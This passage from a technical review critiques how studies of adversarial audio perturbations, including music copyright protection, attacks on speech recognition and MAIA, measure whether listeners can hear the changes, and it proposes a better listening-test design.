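These correlations mostly reflect how well the scores compare different kinds of change. Each forced choice was between two of the six changes to the same clip, so a listener might compare a faint hiss with a large pitch shift. SNR is meaningless for some of these changes. A pitch shift moves every partial to a new frequency, so subtracting the original leaves a signal with about twice the original's power. The SNR is then about −3 dB whether the shift is one semitone or five. Dynamic range compression can also give a low SNR just by making loud passages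 quieter.

The six changes were meant to represent common attacks, but none came from an optimisation against a neural network. Even the Bark-band noise, which Liu and colleagues describe as psychoacoustic, was probably audible in many clips. It had between a tenth and a half of the music's energy in the same band, which put it 3 to 10 dB below the music, and noise usually has to be at least 20 dB below the music to be inaudible. The study therefore shows that common scores rank a mixture of changes poorly, but it doesn't show that they would fail to rank masked perturbations of different strengths.

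Forced choices also can't show whether listeners noticed a change, because a listener has to choose one version even if both sound identical to the original or both sound terrible. Liu and colleagues nevertheless used these choices to test how well each score separated noticeable changes from imperceptible ones, but they don't explain how they decided which changes were noticeable. PAMT scored 81.2% on F₁, a measure that balances missed detections against false alarms, and FAD with MERT scored 63.1%.

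Volunteers used their own headphones in quiet places, which adds uncertainty. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) recommends a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones for claims that people can't hear a perturbation.

PAMT's advantage calls for more caution than the other results. PAMT keeps MERT unchanged and adds a small network that processes its embeddings. Training moves the embeddings of a clip and its altered version closer together, and away from those of other clips. The added network also receives the parameters of the change, such as the size of a pitch shift or the strength of the noise. This information may help the model predict which change sounds worse, but a listener or record company studying an unknown perturbation wouldn't have it, and an optimised perturbation has no simple set of parameters to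 supply.

MERT with a simple trained layer reached 0.55 without this information, which is still better than any existing score in the test. The remaining gain of 0.10 could come from the parameters or from other differences between the two models, such as PAMT's use of the order of sounds. Predicting listeners' choices from the parameters alone would be a useful control.

Liu and colleagues also describe 1,000 unique tracks, but later refer to 3,000 reference tracks in the forced-choice test. Both figures could be right if each track supplied three clips. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but don't say whether they kept any clips from the same track together. If they didn't, PAMT may have trained on other parts of the songs it was tested on, which could inflate its score.

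### A model fitted to listeners' ratings

Duan and colleagues had already built a score from listeners' ratings of altered music and used it to attack YouTube's copyright detector. They made 60 pairs of five-second clips from eight genres. Some altered clips contained white or coloured noise at SNRs of 0 to 15 dB, and others contained extra notes from various instruments. Thirty-five college students rated the difference in each pair from 0 to 5. Ratings below 1 meant the noise was imperceptible, and ratings above 4 meant the clip was very noisy.

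For each pair of recordings, a program measured changes in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. It aligned the two recordings to allow for slight differences in timing, compared them frame by frame, and combined the results into one number per feature. Duan and colleagues then tried five ways to predict the average rating from these four numbers. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They call its prediction qDev.

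The Spearman correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.96 for qDev, 0.39 for the perturbation's Euclidean norm, 0.09 for its max-norm and 0.01 for SNR. The qDev figure is probably too high. Duan and colleagues first describe the random forest's mean squared error of 0.154 as a test result, but later call it the training error. A random forest can fit 60 examples very closely without predicting new ones equally well.

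They did test qDev on new clips, which came from their own attack and three others, one of them based on Qin and colleagues' masking method:

| | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original 60 pairs | 0.154 | 0.39 |
| New clips, 14 of the original listeners | 0.411 | 0.64 |
| New clips, 15 new listeners | 0.585 | 0.76 |

These results are less impressive but more convincing, since neither the clips nor the second group of listeners had contributed to the model. Accuracy varied by genre. For the second group, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about half a point for classical music and 1.1 points for R&B.

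The level of noise can still matter even though SNR's correlation was near zero. Of the four features, loudness mattered most, and removing it more than doubled qDev's error on the original pairs. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a paper on attacks on speaker recognition, ratings of speech with added noise improved gradually as the noise became fainter. SNR probably failed in Duan and colleagues' test because noise and musical notes can have the same power but sound very different. In one of their examples, an added instrument changed the loudness more than noise did, yet its qDev was 2.23, compared with 3.86 for the noise.

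Duan and colleagues used this difference in their attack. Because a program can't compute a gradient for qDev, the attack adds instruments that play the song's existing notes instead of adjusting individual samples. It tries different combinations of the instruments' volumes, looking for one that evades detection with the lowest qDev. Seven instruments with volumes in steps of a tenth of the total allow only 8,008 combinations, so the search has far fewer chances to exploit mistakes in qDev than a gradient-based search has to exploit mistakes in a masking threshold.

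The accuracy of a score fitted to ratings depends heavily on which changes people rated. When Duan and colleagues left the noisy clips out of the training data, the error on new clips rose from 0.411 to 2.005 for the original listeners and from 0.585 to 2.294 for the new listeners. A model used to judge masked perturbations would therefore need many of them in its training data.

An objective score would also need finer resolution. Duan and colleagues caution that a difference of 0.1 in qDev may be smaller than the variation between listeners. On their scale, the midpoints of the "imperceptible" and "quiet noise" ranges are only one point apart, and the typical error for new listeners was about three-quarters of a point.

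## What have listening tests found?

Listening tests have found that masking makes a perturbation much harder to notice but doesn't reliably make it inaudible. People often think an altered clip is clean when they hear it by itself, but they notice a difference more often when they can compare it with the original. Listeners still recognised the singer and the words in vocals protected by SongBsAb, but they called protected songs clean less often than normal ones. Chen and colleagues never asked listeners whether using the backing track as a masker made the perturbation harder to hear.

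### What a test can ask

A perturbation can be audible without spoiling a song. A faint hiss under a chorus may be obvious to someone listening for it and bother nobody else. Equally, a singer can be easy to recognise through loud crackling, as a friend is on a bad phone line. Each kind of test answers a different question:

| Test | What listeners do | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or noisy | Hear one clip and report any noise | Whether people notice the perturbation without the original |
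| Same or different | Hear two clips and report any difference | Whether people notice a change when they can compare |
| Forced choice | Hear two clips and pick the original | Whether people can detect a change, even when unsure |
| MUSHRA | Rate several versions from 0 to 100 beside the original | How much worse each version sounds |
| Opinion score | Rate a clip on a short scale, often 1 to 5 | How good it sounds, or how noticeable the change is, on average |
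| Transcription | Write down the words | Whether the words are still intelligible |

Answers in the clean-or-noisy and same-or-different tests depend partly on how sure people need to be before they report noise or a difference. Researchers need to include unaltered clips to count false alarms. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), a study of attacks on a program that rates speech quality, describes a test in which 35 people compared 30 pairs of clips, including nine pairs of identical clips.

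Forced-choice tests avoid this problem because listeners who are unsure have to guess, and a guess based on a faint impression is right more often than a random one. But the original has to be one of the options, and it wasn't in the music study by Liu and colleagues.

*SirenAttack* (2019) found that participants recognised altered recordings of spoken commands almost as well as the originals, although about half the participants heard noise in the altered versions. The participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, listened to 20 original and 20 altered recordings. They recognised 93.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the altered versions. 38.5% of participants found the altered recordings a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy.

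The order of the questions matters too, because a question can tell people what to listen for. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), researchers played each of six recordings with hidden commands three times to 25 people. After the first playing, they asked whether anything sounded abnormal. They then revealed that the recording contained a voice and asked for any words people had heard. Finally, they listed eight phrases and asked which one was hidden.

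For five of the six recordings, only one or two people picked the right phrase, when random guessing would produce about three correct answers. The paper concludes that the recordings sound like noise and are almost unnoticeable. Sounding like noise may be enough for an attacker, who needs to hide a command, but a record company has to hide the noise as well.

### Masked perturbations in speech

Schönherr and colleagues tested intelligibility and sound quality in a soundproofed room with headphones. For the transcription test, 22 people each wrote down what they heard in 21 clips. Nine were original recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Another nine contained perturbations, three at each of the tolerances λ = 0, 20 and 40 dB. The last three contained the perturbation alone.

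The average word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered clips, so the perturbations had almost no effect on how well people understood the speech. Even the originals caused many errors, probably because the sentences were difficult and none of the participants were native English speakers. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbations alone. When the researchers compared the participants' transcripts with the hidden commands, the only matches were short, common words that were also in the original sentences.

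The MUSHRA test had 30 participants and used three clips each of speech, music and birdsong. For each clip, participants rated a hidden copy of the original, masked attacks at the same three tolerances, and an attack made without masking thresholds, which also served as the anchor. The researchers excluded anyone who rated the hidden original below 90, or the anchor above 90, more than 15% of the time, which left 27 participants.

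Steering the perturbation with a masking threshold raised scores significantly above those of the unmasked versions, which came last for every clip. But apart from the birdsong clip described earlier, listeners usually rated the masked versions below the original, which nearly always got 100, so for most clips they could still hear that something was wrong.

Using the unmasked attack as the anchor slightly biases the test in favour of masking, because the exclusion rule removes people who think the unmasked attack sounds fine. Only three people were excluded, so this can't explain much of the result. Eisenhofer and colleagues also chose an anchor that sounded similar to their attacks but noisier.

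Qin and colleagues tested more directly whether people could detect a perturbation. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, and each answered 20 questions in one of three experiments. The clips came from 100 speech recordings. Each recording had two altered versions, one with a masked perturbation and one with an unmasked perturbation made by Carlini and Wagner's method. Qin and colleagues asked participants to wear headphones, let them replay the clips, and excluded three people who got obvious questions wrong.

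| Question and answer counted | Unaltered audio, or guessing | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? (Yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which clip is the original? (Correct) | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| Are the two clips identical? (No) | 15% | 24% | 76% |

Masking made a large difference on every question. In a direct comparison between the two kinds of perturbation, people also preferred the masked version 83% of the time. But the masked clips did much better on the first question than on the second. A simple model puts the answers on one scale. Suppose people hear the perturbation in a share h of the trials and otherwise answer as they would for unaltered audio, or guess. If q is the observed share of answers and f is the share without any audible perturbation, then

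q = h + (1 − h) f, so h = (q − f)/(1 − f)

For the masked perturbations, h is about 5% on the noise question, 32% in the forced choice and 11% on the question about identical clips. The model is crude because it treats hearing as all or nothing, but it suggests that many people who wouldn't report noise in a single clip can still hear a trace of it when they can compare the clip with the original.

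Which question matters most to a record company depends on the release. Fans of a new song have never heard an unprotected version, so the noise question is closest to their experience. Chen and colleagues also suggest replacing songs already online with protected copies. Fans of those songs may know the original well, so the comparison tests are more relevant.

Fans also replay songs, and practice seems to help listeners notice alterations. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, people were about 3% better at distinguishing altered clips from clean ones in the second half than in the first, a small improvement but after only about ten questions.

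Masking worked much less well for the larger perturbations that Qin and colleagues designed to survive playback in a room. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips with these perturbations, compared with 6% of clean ones, and picked out the original 89% of the time. They still preferred the masked version to an unmasked one in 91% of comparisons.

The false-alarm rate for clean speech was 19% in the earlier experiment and 6% in this one, possibly because clean clips sound cleaner when the others are obviously noisy. If so, a protected song could also seem cleaner in a test that includes a very noisy competitor.

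Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions in a survey taken on a phone or computer. To limit what participants could learn from earlier questions, they put the ones that revealed what an attack sounded like towards the end. But the audio player showed a small picture of each waveform, so participants might have seen extra signal in a pause without hearing it. This could have made the perturbations seem more audible than they were.

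### What listeners heard in protected songs

Chen and colleagues used an online survey with three tasks. For each task, they recruited 120 people in China, who heard Chinese recordings, and 120 in the United States, who heard English ones. Each person did only one task, so 720 people took part. The results were similar in both languages, and the figures below are for the Chinese recordings.

In one task, people heard 37 pairs of singing voices and judged whether the same person sang both. In another, they heard 30 pairs and judged whether the words were the same. Some pairs contained a protected vocal and its original. Others contained a genuine recording and the output of singing voice conversion (SVC) software, to test whether the protection worked.

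| Pair of recordings | Same singer? | Same words? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected vocal and its original | Over 93% answered "same" | Over 92% answered "same" |
| Genuine vocal and unprotected conversion | 39% answered "different" | 7% found the words different or unclear |
| Genuine vocal and protected conversion, known encoders | 97% answered "different" | Over 71% found them different or unclear |
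| Genuine vocal and protected conversion, unknown encoders | 91% answered "different" | Over 56% found them different or unclear |

"Different" in the last column includes partly different words. Listeners' responses in the bottom two rows confirm that SongBsAb disrupts both the singer's identity and the lyrics, though it disrupts the lyrics less when the software uses unfamiliar encoders.

The top row shows that protection mostly leaves the singer and words recognisable. The remaining few per cent may have nothing to do with the perturbation, because people sometimes hear differences between identical clips. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, listeners did so in 15% of answers. Chen and colleagues included no identical pairs, so they can't separate these mistakes from the effect of protection. A vocal can also become noisy without changing the singer or words.

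In the third task, participants judged whether five normal songs and ten protected ones, all with a backing track, sounded noisy. For each song they chose "clean", "noisy" in a way that affected their enjoyment, "noisy" without affecting it, or "not sure".

Listeners called all four types of protected song clean less often than the normal songs, but Chen and colleagues report that a large majority of the protected songs didn't affect listeners' enjoyment. It is hard to tell how many people heard the perturbation, because the researchers give the shares only in a chart and the "no effect" majority combines people who heard nothing with people who heard noise and didn't mind it.

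The labels on the chart stop at 70%, which suggests that people called even the normal songs clean in fewer than 80% of their answers. The accompaniment could be one reason, since the backing track was again "Amazing Grace". A listener who hears a Chinese pop song over an unrelated hymn might report background noise whether or not the vocal is protected, which would make any additional noise from the perturbation harder to detect.

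These answers fit the median PESQ score of 4.1 for protected songs, which suggests good quality but not inaudibility. A company that relied on PESQ alone could easily miss the drop in "clean" answers.

None of the three tasks compared the basic penalty with the refined one, which adds the backing track as a masker. Every protected song in the noise task had a backing track, so it didn't compare accompanied songs with unaccompanied vocals either. The evidence that the joint threshold improves the sound therefore comes entirely from SNR and PESQ.

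### Replacing parts of the music

In *MAIA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also asked listeners about changes to music, but hid the changes by a different method. Their program removes the parts of a track that most influence a classifier and uses a generative model to fill the gaps with similar music that misleads the classifier. This method doesn't depend on masking because it replaces part of the music. A listener might accept a slightly different guitar phrase but reject a hiss at the same level.

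They attacked one model that recognises cover versions and another that identifies genres. A hundred people rated the results from 1, for a highly noticeable change, to 5, for no perceivable difference:

| Attack | Access to the model | Rating, cover songs | Rating, genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Full | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| C&W | Full | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| MAIA | Full | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| NES | Outputs only | 2.8 | 2.5 |
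| ZOO | Outputs only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| MAIA | Outputs only | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The other four are standard methods that add a perturbation without using a masking threshold. MAIA got the best ratings among attacks with the same access. Its average was 4.0, so at most three-quarters of its ratings could have been 5, and only if all the rest were 1. People therefore noticed a change in at least a quarter of the ratings, and in a larger share if most of those who noticed one gave it a 3 or 4. This doesn't support Liu, Zhang and colleagues' description of the changes as largely imperceptible.

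The paper doesn't report how people rated two identical clips, so we don't know whether an inaudible change would have scored 5.0 or, say, 4.6. It also doesn't report how many clips were used or how much the ratings varied, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.2 between two attacks is real or due to chance.

FAD, the computed score that compares embeddings of the music, ranked the six attacks in the same order as the listeners for genres, apart from a tie in the ratings, and swapped only two neighbouring attacks for cover songs. This agreement is much closer than in the earlier music study, where FAD had a correlation of 0.44 with listeners' choices. The comparison here is easier, though, because averaging the scores for each attack cancels out differences between individual clips. FAD may therefore help researchers choose between attacks even if it can't be used to judge whether a particular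 song sounds clean.

### Why "no difference" is hard to prove

In Qin and colleagues' study, people called 23% of the masked clips and 19% of the clean ones noisy. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. If the participants and questions were divided evenly, each figure is based on about 170 answers. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 5 percentage points fewer reports of noise for the masked clips to 13 points more. It would be wider if some people reported noise much more readily than others. The masked clips could therefore have been noticeably noisier, and the forced-choice experiment showed that people could often tell them from the originals.

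Small studies are more likely to find no clear difference between protected and normal songs because they leave more room for chance. In an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' survey, with 30 people per task, participants called one of the four types of protected song clean almost as often as normal songs. With 120 people, all four types did worse. Chen and colleagues also changed SongBsAb between the two versions, so the larger sample may not be the reason. Still, the earlier result was only weak evidence that the perturbation was inaudible.

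Strict significance levels can also mislead. Schönherr and colleagues found no difference in transcription errors at the 1% level, but a level that strict guards against false alarms by making real differences easier to miss. Their conclusion is probably right, because the two averages were nearly identical, but an equivalence test would have been better. The researchers would decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as 2 percentage points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference fell within that limit.

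Playback equipment and background noise can also hide a perturbation. Someone listening on a phone in a café may miss a hiss that is obvious on good headphones in a quiet room. Online studies reach people who listen in ordinary conditions, so they help estimate how many fans will complain, but they are weaker evidence that nobody can hear the perturbation. If a survey doesn't record participants' equipment, readers can't tell which listeners its results apply to.

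Chen and colleagues checked attention in the noise task by inserting three silent recordings and excluding anyone who called one of them noisy. A participant with the sound turned off would pass this check and could call every song clean. The check also removes people who tend to report noise but keeps those who never do. Adding a song with a faint but clearly audible hiss would help, because only someone who could hear it would reliably call it noisy.

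Another common weakness is using too few clips. The 120 people in each noise task gave 1,200 answers about protected songs, but they all heard the same ten. More listeners would make the estimate for those songs more precise without showing how other songs would sound. If the perturbation were clearly audible in a quarter of all songs, a random sample of ten would include none of those songs about 6% of the time, and a sample of three would include none 42% of the time. The problem is worse for music than for speech because songs, such as a crowded dance track and a ballad with long rests, differ so much in how well they hide a perturbation.

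Researchers may also choose clips that favour their method. Schönherr and colleagues tested only attacks that succeeded within 500 steps. Since each step can add noise, the harder cases they left out might have sounded worse.

### A test of the backing track

To isolate the backing track's effect, a study would need three versions of each vocal: unprotected, protected with the basic penalty, and protected with the refined one. The researchers would first adjust the two perturbations until both reduced successful conversions by the same amount, then mix all three vocals with the same backing track at the same level.

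In each trial, a listener would hear three clips of the song in random order, two unprotected and one protected, and pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in three. If listeners picked out the protected clip less often with the refined version than with the basic one, the joint threshold would have made the perturbation harder to hear.

The same listeners should also hear the vocals without the backing track. The refined perturbation might then be easier to notice than the basic one, because the search placed some of it where only the backing track could hide it. If the refined perturbation were harder to notice both with and without the backing track, something other than masking by the backing track, such as the way SongBsAb balances its losses, would have to explain at least part of the improvement.

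Finding that one version is harder to hear doesn't establish that it is inaudible. For that, the researchers could set a limit, such as people hearing the perturbation in no more than 10% of trials. By the earlier formula, this corresponds to 40% correct answers:

0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40

If the perturbation were inaudible, about 330 independent answers would give the study an 80% chance of ruling out a rate of 40% or higher at the 5% level. Answers from the same person or about the same song aren't fully independent, so a real study would need more. Forty people judging 20 songs each would provide 800 answers for each version.

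The songs should have their real accompaniments and come from several genres. MUSDB18, the collection that Chen and colleagues used to test protection by genre, contains separate vocals and backing tracks. The excerpts should include rests and thin passages, where masking is weakest. The researchers should report results for each song, since one bad failure may not be visible in an average.

Participants should hear the normal stereo mix through the same headphones in a quiet room, at a measured volume. A second group could use their own equipment at home. Some participants should be musicians or sound engineers, and some should know the songs well. Letting participants replay the clips would make the perturbations easier to notice, but fans can replay them too.

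A level test would show how much louder the perturbation could be because the backing track helps hide it. For each protected vocal, the researchers would adjust only the perturbation's level until listeners noticed it in half the trials. Suppose that, starting from perturbations that protect equally well, this level was 4 dB higher with the refined penalty than with the basic one. The company could then use the 4 dB gained from the joint threshold for stronger protection or a larger safety margin.

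The question about enjoyment should be answered by a separate group who hear each song only once and don't know it has been altered. People who have spent an hour searching for a faint hiss are no longer typical listeners and may dislike a song they would otherwise have enjoyed.
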